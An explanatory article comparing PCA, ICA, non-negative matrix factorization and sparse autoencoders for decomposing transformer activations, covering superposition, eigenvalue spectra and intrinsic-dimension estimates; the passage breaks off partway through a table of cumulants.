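# PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization of transformer activations compared with sparse autoencoders

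## What does it mean to decompose a model's activations?

Decomposing a language model's activations means rewriting the vectors that the model computes internally as weighted sums of one fixed set of directions. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable property of the text, such as Arabic script or legal terminology, so that a person can look at the weights for a given word and tell what the model represents there. Statistical methods for doing this include principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, and independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which took their present form in the 1990s. Since 2023, much of the work on language models has used a newer method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns its directions from millions or billions of examples. All of these methods solve versions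 of the same problem under different constraints.

### From text to a matrix

A language model processes text as tokens, which are text fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer string takes more than one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studied a small model in which the single Arabic letter ث takes two tokens.

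The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, holds one vector for every token and passes it up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token's vector on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions as

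$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original transformer it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$ are the MLP activations, one per neuron. After any layer, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks so far have added, which is one reason to try decomposing it into a sum.

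Researchers pick one place in the network, run the model over a large body of text, and record the vector at that place, called an activation, for every token. Stacked as rows, the activations form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width, or the number of entries in each vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with residual streams of width 512 and 1,024 in two small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, so their $X$ contains about four trillion numbers. The matrix doesn't record what the model did next, so a method that uses only $X$ has just a cloud of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions to work with.

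### Why single neurons make poor units

The simplest decomposition is to leave $X$ as it is and interpret it column by column, one neuron at a time. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an older vision network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Interpreting one axis at a time suits the residual stream even less. In an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the axes play some part in the computation. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect a feature (a property of the input that the model represents) to line up with any of them.

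Examining neurons one at a time can miss features. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, for example, someone who examined all 512 neurons would not have found the direction for Arabic script that their SAE found. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The direction has 27 neuron coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activity correlates most with the direction responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

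The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions but far more nearly orthogonal ones, and a network can use these if its features are rare enough. Suppose three features share a plane, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. When the first two are present together, both at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. Sharing the plane therefore causes errors only when features are present together.

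Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise without it, so finding them does not establish it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, though nothing here is in superposition. The uncertainty about superposition matters when choosing a method, because some methods can return at most $d$ directions, and how much they must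 miss depends on how many features the model stores.

### One equation, different constraints

Every method here approximates the activations by a product of two matrices:

$$X \approx C D .$$

$D$ is the dictionary, an $m \times d$ matrix whose rows are directions in the $d$-dimensional space. $C$ is an $n \times m$ matrix of coefficients. Each activation $x$ is approximately a sum of the directions $D_j$ in amounts $c_j$, or $x \approx \sum_j c_j D_j$. PCA and ICA first subtract the mean activation from every row, and SAEs subtract a learned vector. A dictionary is undercomplete if $m < d$, complete if $m = d$ and overcomplete if $m > d$.

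The equation alone does not settle much. For any invertible $m$ by $m$ matrix $R$, the product $(CR)(R^{-1}D)$ equals $CD$, so a completely different-looking dictionary gives exactly the same reconstruction. Something further has to pick out one dictionary from the rest, and it has to come from the constraints. Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (2013), already treated PCA, NMF, k-means clustering and sparse dictionary learning as factorizations of one matrix under different constraints. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extend that list to SAEs. In the present notation the constraints are these:

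| Method | Coefficients $C$ | Dictionary $D$ | Number of directions $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | either sign, generally all non-zero | orthogonal unit vectors that give the least squared error | at most $d$ |
| ICA | statistically independent of one another, either sign | either sign, need not be orthogonal | at most $d$ in the classical form |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative, so $X$ must be too | set in advance |
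| Semi-NMF | non-negative | either sign | set in advance |
| SAE | non-negative and sparse, output of a trained encoder | either sign, usually unit length | usually well above $d$ |

The column on signs matters for interpreting directions. If coefficients can be positive or negative, a direction has two ends, and the texts at one end may have no intelligible relation to the texts at the other. If coefficients must be non-negative, a direction can only be absent or present to some degree, and the possible reconstructions fill a cone rather than a whole subspace. Rocchi and colleagues describe the coefficients of the entire family as non-negative, but this is wrong for PCA, where orthogonality does not restrict their sign.

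Strict NMF requires non-negative data, so it works on the ReLU activations of an MLP but not on the residual stream, which contains negative values. Semi-NMF can handle the residual stream because it lets dictionary entries take either sign.

All five methods also assume that features are directions and that they add together. Barez and colleagues review a good deal of evidence for this, such as the success of simple linear classifiers at reading properties off activations. They also review counterexamples in which a feature occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. All five methods have trouble where the assumption fails.

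### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. The SAE's intermediate layer is the row of coefficients $c$, and each unit in it is a latent. For one activation $x$, written as a row, an SAE of the kind that Bricken and colleagues trained computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((x - b_d)\,W_e + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = c\,D + b_d .$$

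The first step subtracts a learned bias $b_d$, which plays roughly the same role as the mean. The encoder matrix $W_e$, with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, then maps the result to $m$ scores, one per latent, and a second bias $b_e$ is added to these scores. ReLU sets every negative score to zero, so $b_e$ acts as a threshold: a latent with a strongly negative bias is inactive unless its score before the bias is high. The resulting $m$ values are the coefficients $c$. The decoder, which is the dictionary $D$, sums the directions of the active latents, weighted by their coefficients, and the last step adds $b_d$ back.

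Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over the activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of non-zero coefficients would be more direct, but a tiny adjustment of the weights does not change that number, so its gradient would be zero. Halving every coefficient and doubling every direction would shrink the L1 penalty without changing $\hat{x}$, so trainers hold the rows of $D$ at unit length. Cunningham and colleagues also tied the two matrices together, setting $W_e$ to the transpose of $D$, so that the same direction detects a feature and writes it back.

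The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which makes the scores of active latents too low. If a single latent is active and its direction accounts for an amount $a$ of the activation, minimising $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$ over its score $c$ gives $c = a - \lambda/2$, which is too low even when the feature is clearly present. The TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping only the $k$ largest scores for each activation and setting the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this design to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a typical setting of $k = 64$ for two models with one to two billion parameters, and training used 2 and 4 billion tokens. Another variant, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

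Sparse autoencoders would add little to older methods without their nonlinearity and sparsity. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a purely linear autoencoder with fewer latents than dimensions does no better than PCA at minimising its loss. A linear autoencoder with at least as many latents as dimensions can copy its input. Sparsity makes an overcomplete dictionary, which has more latents than dimensions, useful. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with as many latents as neurons (512) and with up to 256 times as many (131,072), and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096.

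Some latents in a large dictionary stop firing during training, and trainers have to reset them or give them an extra term in the loss. Sparsity also doesn't determine a unique dictionary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2, changing only the random seed between runs. After they matched the two dictionaries as closely as possible, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

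### Why SAEs displaced older dictionary learning

Sparse, overcomplete dictionaries were in use long before 2023. Neuroscientists fitted them to natural images in the 1990s, and *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) lists several algorithms for fitting them, including K-SVD, which alternates between improving the coefficients and improving the dictionary. Finding the coefficients is the hard part. Given an overcomplete $D$ and an activation $x$, there are $m$ unknowns but only $d$ equations, so the problem has a definite answer only if the coefficients are required to be sparse. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The older methods run an approximate search for each activation, whereas an SAE computes the coefficients with one matrix multiplication and a threshold.

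Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before choosing the SAE, for two reasons. An SAE scales easily to billions of activations, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly extract any feature that the SAE can.

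The argument from scale holds for K-SVD and for the usual NMF solvers, which do not process data in batches. It is weaker for other methods. The 2011 survey also lists online dictionary learning, which suits very large data sets, and Cunningham and colleagues ran an online version of PCA on as much data as they gave their SAEs. The second reason was a concern about what might happen, and there is also an opposite concern, that an encoder that makes a single pass may miss sparse solutions that a proper search would find. Barez and colleagues conclude that the SAE's main advantage over classical dictionary learning is speed, perhaps with some loss of sparsity.

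### Reconstruction, interpretability and steering

Reconstruction asks how close $CD$ comes to $X$. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the total variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2} .$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a method that always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$. An FVU is hard to interpret without the L0, the average number of non-zero coefficients per token. For PCA, the L0 is the number of components kept, while a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ has an L0 of at most 64 no matter how many latents it has.

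Interpretability is harder to measure, and the common method is automated interpretation. A language model reads texts on which a component or latent is active and describes what they share. A language model then uses only that description to predict the activity on other texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among Cunningham and colleagues' first five latents, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a slight negative correlation.

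Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha D_j$ for some strength $\alpha$, and runs the rest of the network as usual to change the output. This is a different kind of test because fitting $C$ and $D$ used no information about the model's output. Bricken and colleagues gave their one-layer model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic-script latent at its highest observed value, and reported that the effect on the continuation matched their interpretation of the latent. Larger tests start from a concept named in advance, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and use a language model to grade whether the steered reply is fluent, answers the prompt and includes the concept.

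## How many dimensions do language model activations occupy?

An activation has $d$ entries, but those entries can depend on one another. If one entry always equalled twice another, the activations would fill at most $d-1$ dimensions, however many tokens $X$ contained. Dependencies in real models are looser, so we have to ignore some small variation when counting dimensions, and the count depends on how much we ignore. It also depends on what we mean by a dimension. PCA counts the straight axes needed to rebuild the whole cloud of activations, while estimates of intrinsic dimension count the independent ways an activation can differ from its near neighbours. For example, rebuilding the shape of a wire bent through a room takes three axes, but the wire's intrinsic dimension is one, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards.

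### PCA and the Eckart-Young theorem

After subtracting the mean activation from every row of $X$, PCA forms the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{n} X^\top X ,$$

which has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the rest holds the covariance of each pair of entries. The principal components are its eigenvectors, the unit vectors $D_j$ (written as rows) for which $D_j \Sigma = \lambda_j D_j$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations along $D_j$. Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric, it has $d$ mutually orthogonal eigenvectors, and by convention $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\lambda_d$ the smallest. The first component is therefore the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to the first, and so on. The coefficient of an activation on a component is their dot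 product.

PCA with $k$ components keeps the first $k$ of these directions as its dictionary. Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank $k$ comes closer to $X$ in squared error. The reason takes only a few lines. Any matrix of rank $k$ equals $CD$ for some $D$ with $k$ orthogonal unit rows. Given $D$, the best coefficients are the projections $C = XD^\top$, and by Pythagoras's theorem the error is

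$$\lVert X - CD \rVert^2 = \lVert X \rVert^2 - \lVert XD^\top \rVert^2 = n\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j - \sum_{j=1}^{k} D_j \Sigma D_j^\top\Big).$$

Minimising the error therefore means capturing as much variance as possible, and no $k$ orthogonal directions capture more than $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$. The lowest FVU that any fixed set of $k$ directions can reach is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d},$$

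and $1 - \mathrm{FVU}_k$ is the explained variance.

The theorem covers only approximations that use the same $k$ directions for every token. A TopK SAE also uses $k$ directions per token, but it chooses them separately for each token, so the theorem does not rule out a lower error than PCA's at the same L0.

### Three ways to summarise a spectrum

The sorted list of eigenvalues is the spectrum of the activations. The explained variance answers one question about it, namely how many components it takes to reach a chosen level of accuracy. A second summary, the participation ratio, needs no chosen level:

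$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If $r$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $r^2/r = r$. Squaring gives the large eigenvalues most of the weight, so a long tail of small ones has little effect. The entropy rank, $\exp(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j)$, where $p_j$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, is more sensitive to the tail. It also equals $r$ when $r$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

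Spectra often roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 768$, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768. These values add up to 7.22 and their squares add up to 1.64, so the participation ratio is $7.22^2/1.64$, or about 32. But keeping 32 components would leave 44% of the variance unexplained. The first component accounts for 14% of the variance, and it takes 21 components to reach 50%, 181 to reach 80% and 373 to reach 90%. The entropy rank is about 152. Both 32 (the participation ratio) and 181 (the number of components that explain 80% of the variance) are fair descriptions of this spectrum, so a count of linear dimensions means little without the rule used to compute it.

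The exponent matters a good deal. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, tabulate the effect for pure power laws. At $d = 768$ they find:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Variance in the first component | Variance in the first tenth of components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9% | 51.9% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 68.2% |
| 1.2 | 23.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.5 | 39.4% | 93.9% |
| 2.0 | 60.8% | 99.3% |

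The paper describes a sharp transition near an exponent of 1.2, below which at least half of the components are needed to explain 80% of the variance. Its own numbers contradict this, since a quarter of the components is enough at an exponent of 1.0 and the share needed changes gradually from row to row.

### Measured spectra

Jha and Reagen also measured the spectra of MLP activations. They trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch on web text, with MLPs one to eight times as wide as the residual stream. At LLaMA's own ratio of 2.67, the two larger models have about 2,050 MLP neurons per layer. In the median layer, the participation ratio was 32 for one and 26 for the other, and the entropy rank was 525 and 514. These layers therefore have a few dozen strong directions and several hundred weak ones. They estimated the power-law exponent for LLaMA activations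 at about 1.1 to 1.3. A pure power law with those exponents would give a participation ratio of 23 or less over 2,048 directions, so a power law fits the largest eigenvalues only roughly.

Widening the layer mostly added weak directions. When the number of neurons grew eightfold, the entropy rank grew eight- or ninefold and the participation ratio only about fourfold. Fitted as a power law in the number of neurons, the entropy rank has exponents of 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 in the three models, where 1 means proportional growth. The exponents for the participation ratio are lower, at 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41, but much less certain. Their confidence intervals (±0.78, ±0.41 and ±0.67) all include 1, and two of them include 0. In the largest model the participation ratio was 23 at six times the width and 80 at eight times. The gap between the two measures is clear, but it remains uncertain how fast the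 number of strong directions grows and whether the result carries over to models with billions of parameters.

The training recipe can change the spectrum as much as size does. Jha and Reagen trained versions of the 250-million-parameter model that normalise activations after each block instead of before it. When the MLP had 2.67 times as many neurons as there were residual dimensions, almost all of its variance fell into one or two directions within a few thousand steps. That model's final perplexity was 1,428, compared with 27 for the narrowest version (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Normalising the MLP's weights prevented the collapse and reduced the perplexity to 25.

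Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured the entropy of the eigenvalues for residual stream activations across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The entropy rises steeply in the early layers and falls in the later ones. This means the variance spreads over more directions and then concentrates again, even though activations in all three models have 4,096 entries at every layer.

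### What can fill the first component

A large first eigenvalue often has a cause other than a single dominant feature. The simplest is a mean that all activations share. In many models, activations lie in a narrow cone away from the origin, so even unrelated tokens have activations with positive cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. Schulte and Rügamer compared last-token activations from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and found average similarities of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia, with little change across layers. For a large sample of unit-length activations, the average similarity almost exactly equals the squared length of their mean. If Pythia's activations were scaled to unit length, the mean would therefore account for about 80% of their total squared length. Without centring, the first principal component would mainly capture this mean, which doesn't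 distinguish one token from another.

Centring removes a shared mean but not an outlier dimension, an entry of the activation that varies far more than the rest. Suppose the 768 entries of an activation are independent, 767 with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 28. That one entry has variance 784, slightly more than the others combined, so the first principal component points along it and explains about half the variance. Rescaling every entry to variance 1 would fix this but would also amplify entries that carry only noise.

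Massive activations have a similar effect through rare tokens. A few tokens, often including the first one in a text, can have activations with enormous norms, nearly all of which comes from a handful of entries. Suppose ordinary activations have 768 independent entries of variance 1, and one token in a thousand has an activation with 100 times the usual norm, always in the same direction. The rare tokens then contribute about 7,670 to the total variance and the ordinary ones only 767. The first component explains 91% of the variance, and the participation ratio falls from 768 to 1.2. A method that reconstructed only this component would have an FVU of 9% but would capture almost nothing about the other 99.9% of tokens. Leaving out the massive tokens, or scaling every activation to the same norm, avoids the problem. Figures for explained variance are comparable only if the data were prepared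 in the same way.

### Counting local coordinates with TwoNN

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates that it takes to describe the data locally. Most estimates of it use only distances between neighbouring points. The most common method, TwoNN (two nearest neighbours), which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, has three steps:

1. For each activation $x_i$, find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
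2. Take the ratio $\mu_i = r_2/r_1$.
3. Average the logarithms of the ratios over all $n$ activations. The reciprocal of that average is the estimate, $\hat q = n / \sum_i \ln \mu_i$.

To see why this works, suppose that the activations lie on a surface of dimension $q$, and that their density hardly changes over the distance $r_2$. Once the second neighbour's distance is fixed, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the $q$-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds some value $\mu$ if the nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius $r_2/\mu$, whose volume is a fraction $\mu^{-q}$ of the larger one. Hence

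$$P(r_2/r_1 > \mu) = \mu^{-q},$$

and the density has dropped out. The average of $\ln\mu$ under this distribution is $1/q$, which gives the formula in step 3.

High dimensions are hard to measure because the estimate depends on tiny differences between distances. By the same formula, the median ratio is $2^{1/q}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.007 in 100. Neighbours are also farther away in high dimensions, where the assumption of constant density is doubtful. Halving the distance to them takes $2^q$ times as many points, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tested TwoNN on artificial data with known dimensions from 2 to 128. It was fairly accurate up to about 20. Above that it usually underestimated the dimension, especially for points in a cube, where those near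 a face or corner lack neighbours on one side. It did well even near 100 dimensions for points on a torus, which has no edges, but nobody knows in advance whether a model's activations are more like the cube or the torus.

Two related estimators use more distant neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel compares the distance to a far neighbour with the distances to all the closer ones. GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, compares the distances to two neighbours further out, typically the $s$-th and the $(s/2)$-th, so a researcher can measure dimension at a chosen scale $s$.

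### Estimates from layer to layer

The early evidence on transformers came from protein and image models. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged the activations over each sequence and applied TwoNN to each layer. In three sizes of the protein model ESM-2, the estimated dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, dropped to a plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again at the end. In image models, it peaked at similar values but fell only to about 22. In both families, the layers after the peak best grouped related proteins or images of the same class.

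*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) later found a similar hump in 28 open-weight language models answering multiple-choice questions, most clearly in the MLP outputs. In most of the models, the peak was near the layer where the model began to favour one answer confidently.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured the residual streams of six models on passages from Wikipedia, with about 1,800 activations per layer. The highest estimates in any layer after the embedding were:

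| Model | Width $d$ | TwoNN | MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The peak TwoNN estimates are between 1% and 3% of the width, and they barely change when the width more than doubles. Mabrok takes this as confirmation that the activations lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

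### How much depends on the sample

That conclusion looks less secure given an older measurement of the same GPT-2 model. Sharma and Kaplan also used TwoNN, and estimated more than 90 dimensions from 10,000 activations, each from the last token of a different text, but only about 7 from the 1,024 tokens of a single passage. The choice of tokens probably explains most of the difference between these estimates. Mabrok recorded every position in each passage, so many activations had neighbours from the same text, as in the measurement that gave 7. Sharma and Kaplan doubted that a single number could describe the data.

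In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) varied the number of distinct nouns in a sample from 1 to 10,000 but kept the sample size at 10,000 activations. Each activation came from a noun at the end of a passage of up to four sentences. They applied GRIDE at six scales to activations from eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

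Activations for the same word tend to cluster together. If a sample of $n$ activations contains $w$ words equally often, each cluster has $n/w$ members. While the scale $s$ is below $n/w$, all the neighbours the estimator uses can be the same word, and it measures how that word's activations vary with context. This is the local regime. Once $s$ reaches $n/w$, the farther neighbour has to be a different word, and from $s = 2n/w$ the nearer one does too. The estimator then measures how words are arranged relative to one another, which is the global regime. With 10,000 activations and $s = 128$, the switch should begin at about 78 distinct words. The formula has no fitted parameters, and it predicted the switch correctly at every scale and in every model. The clustering is nearly perfect in early and middle layers but weakens in later ones, where only 20% to 40% of neighbours are the same word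 in samples with many different words.

The regime can change which group of words has the higher intrinsic dimension. In an ordinary sample with over 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions, nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. A switch between regimes can also create a false peak in the late layers. The broad hump in the middle layers appears in both regimes, which is good evidence that the model's geometry changes there.

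Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates cannot be measuring a true dimension. Almost every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such an operation can map a surface onto a line but can't spread a line into a surface, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers. This objection is strong for image classifiers, where each layer's activation depends only on the previous layer's. It is weaker for a single token in a language model, because attention brings in information from other tokens. The dimension of one token's activations can therefore rise even when that of the whole sequence does not.

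Another argument applies to language models. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible texts, and the activations are a countable set of separate points, which has intrinsic dimension zero. Any positive estimate therefore describes the activations at a scale coarse enough for the separate points to look continuous.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. In the early layers of the models they studied, near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, so the ratios of their distances shrink towards 1 and the estimate rises. The resulting profile closely resembles that of the eigenvalue entropy. This resemblance doesn't prove that one quantity drives the other, but it is consistent with the hump remaining after a change of scale, even though its height changes. The height depends on scale, so the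 shape of a profile is better evidence than its peak value.

### Few local dimensions, many features

A model can use more features than the intrinsic dimension of its activations, so even if an estimate of 20 were exactly right, a dictionary of 20 directions might not be enough. Take again the three features that share a plane, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that only one is present at a time, in varying strength. Every activation then lies on one of three rays from the origin. Anywhere on a ray except the origin, the only way to move is along it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, even though the plane has two dimensions and there are three features.

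The same happens on a larger scale. If each token uses $k$ of $m$ directions, with $k$ below $d$, then the tokens that use a particular set of $k$ directions fill a $k$-dimensional region, and the full dataset is a union of these regions. A finite union has the same dimension as its highest-dimensional member, as Schulte and Rügamer point out in extending their argument to data on several surfaces. The intrinsic dimension is therefore $k$, the number of features active at once, however large $m$ is, so it can't be used to estimate how many features the model has in total.

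Consider a hypothetical model of width 768 with 16,384 features in random directions, where each token activates 20 features and all features are active equally often and with similar strengths. The intrinsic dimension of its activations is 20, and the participation ratio is about 734 because the features together spread the variance almost evenly over the whole space. Both figures are far below the number of features. TwoNN would not return 20 on a realistic sample. There are about $10^{66}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 16,384, so hardly any two tokens would share the same set, and nearest neighbours would lie in different 20-dimensional regions. A low TwoNN estimate from a real model therefore suggests that neighbouring activations share most of their active features, as occurrences of one word in similar contexts probably do.

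In this example, PCA with 20 components would explain less than 4% of the variance, and by the Eckart-Young theorem no other fixed set of 20 directions would explain more. But 20 directions are enough to rebuild any single activation exactly if they are chosen separately for each token from the full dictionary of 16,384.

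## Why can an orthogonal or undercomplete basis not separate superposed features?

Any $d$ linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation in $d$ dimensions exactly, however many features the model stores there, but exact reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are separated. Separation also requires each feature to have a coefficient that changes with that feature and no other. A basis of at most $d$ directions has at most $d$ coefficients, so if the model stores $m > d$ features, at least $m-d$ of them have no such coefficient.

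### Counting coordinates

We can also make this argument in terms of rank. Suppose the activation is exactly $x = cD$, where $D$ now holds the true directions of the $m$ features and $c$ their true coefficients. A linear readout multiplies $x$ by a $d \times m$ matrix $V$ and returns $cDV$. This equals $c$ for every $c$ only if $DV$ is the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $DV$ has rank at most $d$, so no linear readout can recover every $c$ when $m > d$.

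The same fact gives a lower bound on the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, considers $m$ features in $d$ dimensions whose coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A linear readout of the coefficients then has a total squared error of at least $m-d$ times the variance of one coefficient, so it leaves on average at least $1 - d/m$ of a coefficient's variance unexplained. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that is at least 95%. The reconstruction of $x$ can still be perfect despite this error in the coefficients.

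An orthogonal basis can fail to separate features even when there are no more features than dimensions. For example, two independent features with equal variance and coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ might have directions 60 degrees apart in a plane. Because the directions are linearly independent, a linear readout can separate the features exactly. Projecting onto a direction perpendicular to feature 2, for instance, isolates feature 1. An orthogonal dictionary, however, can align with at most one of the two directions, and PCA aligns with neither. Its first component points halfway between them and has a coefficient proportional to $c_1 + c_2$, while its second has a coefficient proportional to $c_1 - c_2$. The variances along these components are 1.5 and 0.5 times the variance of a single feature. Because these variances differ, PCA's components are uniquely determined up to sign, and both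 mix the two features.

### Three features in a plane

With three features in a plane, both problems occur together. Take again the three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, now with coordinates:

$$D_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad D_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad D_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Suppose the three coefficients are independent and follow the same distribution, which is zero for most tokens and positive for the rest. If each has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance matrix of the activations is

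$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\big(D_1^\top D_1 + D_2^\top D_2 + D_3^\top D_3\big) = \tfrac32\,\sigma^2 I .$$

Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so PCA cannot single out one pair of axes. On a finite sample it still returns a pair, but sampling noise determines which pair, and a new sample can give one at any angle.

More data won't help, because the covariance matrix contains no trace of the three directions. Higher-order statistics might. Cumulants are convenient here because the cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their cumulants. The second cumulant is the variance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are. Multiplying a quantity by $a$ multiplies its $r$-th cumulant by $a^r$. Projecting the activations onto a line at angle $\theta$ from $D_1$ multiplies each coefficient by the cosine of the angle between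 the line and the feature's direction, so the $r$-th cumulant of the projection is

$$\kappa_r(\theta) = \kappa_r\big[\cos^r\theta + \cos^r(\theta - 120^\circ) + \cos^r(\theta + 120^\circ)\big],$$

where $\kappa_r$ is the cumulant of a single coefficient. The bracket works out as follows:

| Cumulant | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|
| Second (variance) | $3/2$ |
| Third (skewness) | $\tfrac34\cos 3\theta$ |
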